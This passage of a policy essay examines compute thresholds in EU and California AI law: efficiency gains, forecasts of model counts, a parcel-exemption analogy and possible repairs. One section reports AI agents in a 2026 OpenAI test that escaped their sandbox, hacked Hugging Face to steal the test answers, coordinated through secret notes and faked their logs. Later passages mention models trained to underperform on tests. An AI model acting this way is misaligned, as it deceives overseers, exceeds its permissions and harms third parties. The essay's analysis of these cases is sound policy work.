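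*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated the benefit of such techniques, including better prompts, tools such as web browsers, methods that choose among several answers, and some light fine-tuning. Most of them improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform a task as well as one trained with 4 × 10²⁵, which is four times the EU's threshold. The benefits vary by task, so the smaller model would not match the larger one in general.

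Users also control part of this computation. A developer can test a model with short answers and find that it fails at a dangerous task, but a determined user may later get it to succeed by paying for a thousand attempts. A regulator can't work out how much that user will spend, even from the exact training compute.

The boundary between use and training is not fixed either. If a developer saves a model's best answers and trains a new version on them, the Commission would normally count the computation that produced those answers as part of training, even though the same operations did not count while the model was serving customers.

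| Computation | European Commission's guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that do not contribute to the final model | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count |

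The last row would be hard to count toward a threshold. A developer doesn't know before release how many questions people will ask, and a weak but popular chatbot would use far more computation than a dangerous model with ten users.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some incidents fall outside the law for reasons unrelated to compute. In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without permission, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

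OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that this one "did not meet the threshold". He could have meant that the models had used too little training compute. According to other accounts, the reason was that OpenAI was still testing the models, or that the law defines an incident narrowly.

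Little evidence supports the compute explanation. Nine months earlier, the analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment had estimated that recent OpenAI models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Snow's office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, a reason that concerns the type of incident rather than compute. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, did say at the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, but Mission Local understood her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident.

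A comparison with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also counts against the compute explanation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill's compute threshold was also 10²⁶ operations, so if Wiener is right, something other than the threshold must explain the difference.

The definition of an incident explains much more. SB 53 covers four kinds:

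- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply in a test designed to provoke such deception.

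A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The accounts of the attack mention no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so the attack doesn't fit any of the first three kinds.

The fourth is closer, because the agents faked their logs. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not deception. That leaves whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state evidently thought it did not, but it is at least arguable that it did, because 700 agents cooperated in an unauthorised attack.

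SB 53 applies to a developer from the start of training, and its definition of an incident does not require the model to be on the market. The stage of development matters mainly because the law makes an exception for tests and requires a public report only when a developer releases a model.

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The second change would matter more for an attack like this one. California's November recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also include broader incident reporting and independent testing at every stage.

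So the attack is poor evidence that the compute threshold was too high. The same definition of an incident would have applied if California had set the threshold at 10²⁵ or even 10²⁴ operations. SB 53 also did not cover a hijacking of a German website in May that Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents, or similar intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

### More models above the threshold

Efficiency gains allow capable models to stay below a fixed threshold, but growing budgets push more models above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have exceeded each threshold by the end of 2028.

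They first projected how much compute the industry will use for AI and what share will go to training. They then used past data to estimate how developers divide training compute between large and small models. Repeating the calculation with many plausible values gave them a range for each threshold that had a 90 percent chance of containing the true number.

| Threshold | Forecast number of models by the end of 2028 |
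|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold is expected to rise every year. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is half the compute of the largest training run if that run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a hundredth if it uses 10²⁷. Developers train many more mid-sized models than models near the record, so a fixed threshold covers a growing share of new models as the record rises.

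If a threshold instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, the number of new models covered each year would hardly change. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

Public counts are still well below the forecasts. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. That total would have to grow by about 42 percent a year to reach 103 by the end of 2028, or by about 94 percent a year to reach 306. Neither rate is implausible given how quickly the industry has been expanding its budgets.

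The forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP looks less reliable. Only a few models exceeded that threshold in October 2025, according to analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment, and reaching even 45 would require several companies to cross it repeatedly. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that at least one leading company has needed to cross it less often than outsiders assumed. Kumar and Manning projected compute from past trends, so their forecast will be too high if developers use efficiency gains to train smaller models.

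A method that lets a developer reach an old capability with a sixth of the compute also makes large training runs more productive, so a company with enough chips can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and get further ahead. Both effects are likely to continue, so by 2028 regulators could have many more models above the threshold to supervise, while increasingly capable models below it go unexamined.

How serious this is depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to supervise only the most advanced models, whatever those can do, a fixed threshold covers too many as training budgets grow. It misses some of the models they want to cover if their aim is to supervise every model with some dangerous skill, because efficiency gains let developers reach that skill with less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 would match one trained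 with 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. The later model would be no less dangerous than the earlier one, even though it might be unremarkable by then.

### Hooker's criticism and the defence of a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. No model in public use then met the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Hooker inferred that lawmakers were acting on a belief about future models rather than known harms from existing ones.

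One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 that later and much smaller models outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. The second model has less than 5 percent as many parameters, but its developer trained it on far more text, so the gap in compute is smaller:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon 180B

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B

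The better model used about a fifth of the compute and came out only seven months later. This comparison may exaggerate the trend, because Falcon may have been inefficient for its time. But the comparison shows that ranking models by training compute can place a weaker model above a better one.

Hooker also noted that computation at the time of use can make models more capable, and that particular skills, such as writing malicious software, are hard to predict.

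Heim and Koessler agreed in the same year that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defended it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Regulators should then use tests of the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. On this view, a weak model that exceeds the threshold does little harm to the system, because the developer can test it and show that it is safe.

The defence works well against the objection that a compute threshold covers harmless models. It is less effective when the threshold misses dangerous ones, since the second stage applies only to the models that the first selects. Suppose ten of 100 new models have a dangerous skill. If the threshold covers 30 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, tests can clear the 21 harmless models and the regulator misses one dangerous model. If efficiency gains leave only five dangerous models above the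 threshold, even perfect tests will miss the other five.

Heim and Koessler expected lawmakers to adjust the threshold and use other measures alongside it. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

California's SB 53 has no such second stage. A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must meet the law's requirements whatever its test results, and no official can extend the law to a model below that figure. According to the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill in 2025 to exclude all foundation models below the compute threshold, partly to address opponents' concerns. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to California's law than to the EU's.

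Even in the EU, designation usually comes late. Developers must notify the Commission of models that will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can know about such a model before training ends. For a model below the threshold, officials may have no evidence of unusual capability until people outside the company can test it. If the developer has published the model's parameters by then, designation can impose duties on the developer but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

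## The argument from parcels to compute, premise by premise

Developers can fit increasingly capable models under a fixed compute threshold, much as sellers fitted a growing trade under the customs limits. The argument that compute thresholds will fail for the same reason has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An exemption that applies to each unit separately fails when qualifying units become cheap to multiply.
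2. Compute thresholds apply to each unit separately.
3. Developers can cheaply multiply units or divide large ones.
4. What happens below the threshold matters in total.
5. So compute thresholds will fail as the parcel exemptions did.

In this argument, a threshold fails when the activity it exempts defeats the purpose of the law, even if everyone obeys the law's wording. A threshold that exempts thousands of harmless models has not failed.

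The argument also holds only if "unit" means the same thing throughout. In the EU and California the unit is the model, so dividing a training run among ten data centres does not support the third premise.

### Cheap units and the purpose of an exemption

The growth in parcels supports the first premise, and a Japanese tax offers similar evidence. Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989 with a threshold that favoured small firms. Onji, in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of companies before and after the change and found a new cluster just below the threshold. Large firms had turned parts of their business into separate companies. This splitting was quick and pervasive but, as with American parcels, it explained little of the lost revenue. Onji attributes to it only 3.4 percent of the revenue lost through the preferential rules.

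Defenders of the customs exemption can reply that growth in parcel volume doesn't mean the exemption failed, because shoppers gained from it. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal also show that, in theory, a threshold can benefit the importing country because some foreign sellers cut their prices to get below it.

Whether the exemption failed therefore depends on its purpose. Congress first exempted small parcels to save customs work, and a billion parcels a year that needed screening but brought in no duty defeated that purpose, though the exemption still served its later aim of helping shoppers. Cheap units defeat an exemption only if its purpose depends on their total, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise.

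### What the thresholds leave out of the count

The second premise is true of the laws in force. If a developer trains 20 different models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no single model reaches the EU's threshold. Neither the EU nor California adds up the compute of separate models.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. It still considers thresholds useful for identifying potentially capable models at the training stage.

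### Copying a model, splitting a run and using less compute

The third premise is true of copying. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the parameters of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. A connection of 1 gigabit a second can transfer that in a little over two hours:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

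Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Copying a model is far cheaper than making another shirt, and it adds nothing to the training compute, so if a model is exempt, a million copies of it are exempt too.

Splitting a training run is expensive compared with splitting a shipment into parcels, and the developer still has to count the whole run toward the threshold. Training many small models saves nothing either, since each needs its own compute.

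A developer could also just use less compute, but Heim and Koessler object that this generally means a weaker model. By contrast, a seller who cut a coat's price to $800 still sold the same coat. The objection is strong when a developer is choosing a training plan this month, but it weakens over several years as methods improve.

### Whether harm adds up

Lost duty is a sum. If r is the duty rate and v₁ to vₙ are the values of n parcels, the duty lost on all of them is:

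r × v₁ + r × v₂ + … + r × vₙ = r × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

At a rate of 10 percent, a thousand $50 parcels cost the treasury $5,000, exactly as much as one $50,000 load.

Many other things have little value until they are complete. Fennell's *Slices and Lumps* (2019), a book about division and aggregation in law, gives the example of a bridge, which is useless if one section is missing. Economists call such goods lumpy. If a dangerous skill is lumpy, a thousand models that can each do half of the work may be no closer to finishing it than one such model.

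Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested whether many runs of a weak model can match a strong one. They gave 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The large model got 64.3 percent right when it answered each question once. The small model stayed below 53 percent however the researchers combined its answers, even when it used more computation than the large one.

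In one method, five copies of a model propose answers over three rounds, reading each other's earlier proposals, and a final model combines the results. The researchers tried both sizes in both roles:

| Model that proposes answers | Model that combines them | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 51.2% |
| 8 billion | 70 billion | 52.9% |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 69.6% |
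| 70 billion | 70 billion | 71.4% |

A strong model could do little with weak proposals. The result may not hold for newer systems, since neither Llama model had the training in long reasoning that is now common. The researchers also ran both models in a compressed form that may have hurt the small one more. They note that earlier studies found small models beating larger ones after many attempts.

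Much depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make success almost certain. Repeated attempts help an attacker who is guessing passwords, because the account opens when a guess is right. They help much less if the attacker gets 1,000 plans for a weapon and can't tell which one works. If the model has no chance of succeeding, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

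### Many agents on one task

AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, can also divide the work instead of repeating it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. All were copies of the same model. With eight hires, its score on a test of mathematical proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. But across the researchers' tests, letting a single agent think for longer recovered about four-fifths of the gain from teamwork. The team's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Teamwork brought no gain on coding tests, and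 two other models without this training usually did worse in teams than alone.

Teams of agents can also perform worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same amount of computation. The teams' results ranged from an 80.8 percent improvement on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, to a 70 percent drop on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Extra agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than 45 percent of a task's problems, because coordination used up computation and there was less left to gain.

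These experiments make it unlikely that someone could replace a frontier model simply by running many weak ones. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, nevertheless argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations and a fourth writes the report. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. The paper warns that people might not immediately recognise such a system, since no single model would pass a test for general intelligence.

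If they are right, the fourth premise holds in a stronger form than it does for parcels, because the group can do more than the sum of what its members can do. The example only partly supports this, since the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single capable agent with all four tools might do as well.

*The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) offers some empirical support. It finds that the prediction error of a pool of models falls steadily as their combined parameter count grows, and can fall below what a single larger model would reach. But the error is measured using the best prediction in the pool for each piece of text, and a real user would have to know in advance which model would predict best.

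Interaction between agents can also make their combined risk greater than the sum of their individual risks. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", and cites agents that harmed other agents or destroyed shared resources to get materials faster. Testing each model separately would not rule out such behaviour, whether the models are exempt or above the threshold.

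### Harms that do accumulate

Losses from fraud add up almost as neatly as lost duty. If criminals use exempt models to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the victims lose $2 billion. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computation needed for fraud, sexual extortion and disinformation campaigns based on real cases. Ten older Nvidia chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. Puri assumes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models could carry out every campaign.

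California's law wasn't written for harm spread over many incidents. The total harm from the 200,000 frauds is above its $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, but that threshold applies to a single incident, so the frauds would count only if a court treated them as one. Fennell describes the same difficulty in other areas of law, where a careless act may look excusable alone but not as part of a pattern.

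Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor response to these frauds. Puri found that ordinary work, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to stop the criminals would also apply to hospitals, laboratories and call centres.

Accumulated harm might still become catastrophic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. On this view the fourth premise is true even of modest models, although the harms do more than add up, because each disruption makes the next one worse. This hypothesis about how societies break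 down is much harder to test than a claim about lost customs duty.

So the fourth premise is true of fraud and of attacks that succeed by repetition, but mostly false of skills that only a capable model has, which are the main reason for the compute thresholds.

### Incentives and visibility

Even where harm adds up, people will evade the limit only if they have a reason to stay below it and a fair chance of getting away with it. Shippers and AI developers differ in both respects.

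| | Parcels under the former US exemption | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Millions of buyers and many sellers | A few dozen developers near the thresholds, but millions of users |
| Gain from staying exempt | Duty and fees on every parcel | Less testing, reporting and security work |
| Cost of dividing | Extra postage | More chips and often a weaker model |
| What an inspector can see | The parcel, but rarely the rest of the order | Large data centres and their power use, but rarely the purpose |
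| Effect of crossing the limit | A payment | Duties to report and manage risks |

The exemption saved $10 to $18 on an average $54 parcel from China, or between a fifth and a third of the price, before any broker's charge. The parcel avoided about $8 in duty, plus the fees for the simpler kind of customs declaration, which American Action Forum puts at $2.22 to $9.99.

A developer who considers hiding a training run faces a different calculation. Evasion pays only if:

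savings from exemption > extra cost of hiding + (chance of detection × penalty)

Rahman's estimates imply that hiding a run at the EU's threshold adds roughly $20 million to the cost of the hardware. A developer that hides a run therefore loses money, even with no chance of detection, unless complying with the extra duties would cost more than that. This expense probably deters companies more than California's fines do, since the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 1 percent of the cost of a training run at California's threshold.

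Ansari proposes a similar test for technical safeguards against companies, which is that the safeguards need only make evasion more expensive than compliance. By that standard, the present laws are fairly safe from splitting. But a developer who has found a more efficient training method saves money by staying below the threshold, because the method uses less compute. That developer doesn't have to hide anything and may not be thinking about the law.

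A customs officer can open any parcel, but there are far too many to open them all, and little shows which ones belong together. Large training runs, by contrast, are few and use a lot of electricity. According to Ansari, BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Inspectors can detect large groups of chips from their power use or heat, but these signs alone don't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

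Missing a few cases can also matter more in AI regulation than in customs. A customs service that collects 99 percent of the duty loses only 1 percent of the revenue, but a regulator that examines 99 of 100 capable models may miss the only one that matters. Because harm from AI models doesn't add up as lost duty does, a compute threshold is less vulnerable to large numbers of weak models but more vulnerable to a single strong one.

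### The conditions in *The Closing Window*

Barnett sets out two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models that developers can train below the threshold must not become dangerous. If the first condition holds, developers can't easily split a training run to avoid monitoring. The second means that the exempt models would do little damage.

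Neither of the equivalent conditions held for parcels. Sellers didn't need a large, visible shipment to reach American buyers, and the exempt parcels had a large effect in total.

For AI, several developments could undermine the conditions, and Barnett rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Development | Condition it threatens | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Training spread over many small sites | Large, monitored clusters | Difficult |
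| More efficient training methods | Both | Almost impossible |
| New designs, or much more computation at the time of use | Mainly harmless models below the threshold | Almost impossible |

Rising efficiency threatens both conditions because a dangerous model might first need less compute than the threshold and later need only a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible.

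"Dangerous" here covers models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. An exempt model may therefore violate the second condition even if it is harmless when released.

Barnett envisages a much stricter system than the laws in the EU and California. It would ban training above a threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that undermines the limit. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to governments that rely on legal liability or company reports. A reporting law can work without monitored clusters as long as developers are honest. But it still depends on models below the threshold being safe, since even honest developers don't have to report exempt models.

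### Which version of the argument survives

The version of the argument based on splitting is the weakest, because it works only against rules that count compute separately for each data centre or cloud customer. Developers can also exploit some gaps between successive companies or between teacher and student models, but these are faults in particular aggregation rules.

The argument from volume is partly right. Copies of exempt models are nearly free, and fraud committed with them adds up, so compute thresholds leave a serious problem to other laws. But this doesn't show that the thresholds fail to identify the most capable models, unless groups of weak agents turn out to be much better than experiments so far suggest.

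Rising capability is the most serious threat, and the argument for it needs neither cheap splitting nor harm that adds up:

1. A fixed threshold fails when models below it gain the abilities that lawmakers wanted to supervise.
2. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.
3. So a threshold that stays fixed will eventually fail.

One could reject the conclusion by arguing that efficiency gains will stop before models with dangerous abilities can be trained with less compute than the threshold, or that society will have learned to defend itself by then. Either is possible, but the recent pace of progress gives little reason to rely on efficiency gains stopping in time.

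The parcel case provides less support for this version of the argument. The closest customs parallel is the rise in tariffs on Chinese goods, which increased the duty the treasury lost on each exempt parcel. When the United States ended the exemption, it could at least charge duty on every later parcel. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model that was below the threshold, lawmakers can't recall the copies by passing a new law, and the harm from each copy can add up.

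## Ways to repair a compute threshold

Lawmakers could address models that gain capability below the threshold by moving the threshold or measuring something other than compute. They could address splitting by collecting records of chips and who buys or rents them. Some of these repairs are already law, and others are before a legislature.

### A lower threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that large developers' duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's figure and a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. It also called that month for governments to be able to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026).

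The lower figure would probably cover most of the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But at the estimated rates of efficiency gains, a tenfold cut offsets only 15 to 27 months of progress. After that, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold again.

A lower threshold also covers more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover about twice as many as the higher one by the end of 2028. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, one of 10²⁵ costs about $10 million, which many startups can afford. Anthropic's limit, which covers only large developers, would exempt these startups, including any that train a dangerous model.

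In customs terms, this is a partial abolition. It leaves a smaller exemption that erodes in the same way.

### Power to change the number

Lawmakers can avoid repeated votes by letting an agency move the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure when technology changes, such as through better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

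The Commission's other power, to designate a single model below the threshold, has more safeguards. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. These safeguards make the power harder to abuse, but they don't address its main weakness, that officials often learn about a model too late.

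In California, SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can check them. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, because a model's capabilities can't be tested before it is trained. Anthropic's disclosure came four weeks before the first deadline, so the department has strong new evidence that 10²⁶ is too high. But it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

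In 2024, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed, would have let the Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation. The bill also combined compute with cost. A fine-tuned model would have been covered only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, an amount that would have risen with inflation each year. Indexing to inflation works badly for compute. If inflation is 3 percent in a year when the price of an operation halves, a developer can buy 2.06 times as many operations before reaching the dollar limit.

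An agency could use such powers to rewrite the law, either by lowering the threshold until it covered almost every developer or by raising it to please one company. The American parcel exemption illustrates this risk. Congress had forbidden the Treasury to set the limit below $800, but customs still suspended the whole exemption by using its power to make exceptions.

A legislature could confine the agency to a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and leave no other way around it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, however, an agency that started at the top of that range would reach the bottom in about 31 months:

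log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.57 years

### A threshold that moves by itself

A formula would leave less to an agency's judgment. The threshold could be a fixed share of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would newly cover 14 to 16 models a year, a steady workload that a regulator could plan its staff around.

This helps with the growing number of large models but makes the problem of rising capability worse. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP today and grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. The table compares three rules that all start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column gives the compute needed today to match the strongest exempt model two years from now.

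| Rule | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Strongest exempt model, in today's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of the largest run | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Falls sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ |

Under the relative rule, exempt models become 25 times as strong by this measure as they would under a fixed threshold. The rule may be acceptable if lawmakers only want to supervise the most advanced models at any given time, but it is a bad one if they want to supervise every model that could help build a weapon.

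A relative threshold also depends on compute figures that other companies keep secret. A developer can calculate its own compute but not a rival's, and outsiders' guesses about Anthropic's models may have been at least three times too high. A regulator would have to collect each developer's figures in confidence and publish an official threshold, perhaps once a year. Even then, a developer could fall outside the law because a competitor had trained a model with more compute.

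The falling threshold in the last row keeps the capability of exempt models constant only if lawmakers correctly guess how fast the compute needed for a given capability will fall. Barnett cites estimates of a threefold to sixtyfold fall each year. Over two years, those rates would lower the threshold by a factor of 9 or 3,600.

Small firms would also pay for it. To cover at the end of 2028 what 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve when California's governor signed SB 53, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³:

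10²⁶ / 6^3.25 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

A run of that size costs about $300,000 at the price above. It is also only three times the compute threshold that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

### Counting the company

Another repair is to change the unit the law counts, as the EU did when it replaced its exemption per consignment with a duty per item. AI law would move to a larger unit, from the individual model to the company and everything it develops. Dean Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds in 2024, argued for this approach with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested research spending as one possible trigger.

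A company-level rule closes the gaps left by efficient models, student models distilled from a hidden teacher, and experiments whose results improve a later model. In the earlier example of ten experiments and a final model, the company has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP no matter how the law separates one model from another.

SB 53 is only a partial repair, because a company's revenue matters only if it has a model above the compute threshold. According to the California Assembly, a committee added the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

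A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists more ways to identify a large AI company:

- a market value above $10 billion, if AI makes up a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
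- more than 500 employees working on AI
- training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a figure that a commission would set

The company must also develop or control frontier AI systems, which should exclude a retailer that just spends a lot on software. A startup that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would escape SB 53's heavier duties, but the test for capital would cover it.

Companies could try to get around these tests too. An accountant can label research as product development or move it to a sister company, much as large Japanese firms created separate companies to gain a tax advantage. Rules that add up affiliates' figures would help with the use of sister companies. But company-level rules do little about a small team with a dangerous model, or about a training run shared among volunteers, where there may be no company to test.

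Revenue and spending are also indirect measures of AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring all the compute a company uses. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. It would then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and publish each category's share.

Dean and Larsen want to use these figures to slow AI development. In their example, research on capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute at first and 20 percent after the slowdown. For a company with 100 million chip-hours a month, that would move 46 million chip-hours to other work, such as serving customers. A law could use the same log to set a threshold, with duties for any company that used more than a set amount of compute on capabilities research.

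The log would have to be reliable even when companies have strong incentives to cheat, for example by calling an experiment "safety research" or hiding it among customers' jobs. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. However, auditors could learn trade secrets and see what customers were doing, because the log records who ran each job and on what data.

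### Tested capability

Lawmakers could also replace the compute threshold with legal obligations for models that show dangerous skills in tests, much as customs officers can open a parcel instead of trusting the invoice. Efficiency gains would no longer affect coverage, because the law would apply to a model that can write a computer virus whether its developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

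SB 53 already uses tests in a limited way. The California Assembly describes amendments that required developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeds them. But these duties apply only to developers already covered by the law because of their compute, and each developer chooses its own thresholds.

A general rule based on tests would need a way to choose which models to test. Testing every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would be a huge job, so the rule would probably still need compute or company size as a first filter. Tests also come later than a compute estimate. By the time a model fails one, its developer has already paid for most of the training, and the model may already be worth stealing.

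*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once strong models can all solve nearly every problem in a test, it can no longer distinguish between them. Harder problems take experts longer to write and check, and a law that names a particular test would soon need to name a new one.

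Developers could also game a test. They usually want high scores, which attract customers, but a legal threshold would reward low ones. Making a model fail a test of ordinary programming would put off buyers. But few buyers care how well a model plans a biological attack, so a developer could train it to do badly on test questions about this without removing the underlying skill.

The recent debate over pre-training loss shows how hard it is to choose a score that nobody can game. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies not cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of this proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Perplexity is another way to express loss.

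Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains words like "size" and "zero", so its perplexity would understate its ability. Pachocki had already acknowledged other problems, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that models improve after pre-training. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. Kaplan also values loss, as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

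One reason to use both compute and tests is that they fail in different ways. A model trained to score low on a test can still exceed the compute threshold, and a model that stays under the threshold because of a more efficient training method can still score high on the test.

### What California is considering

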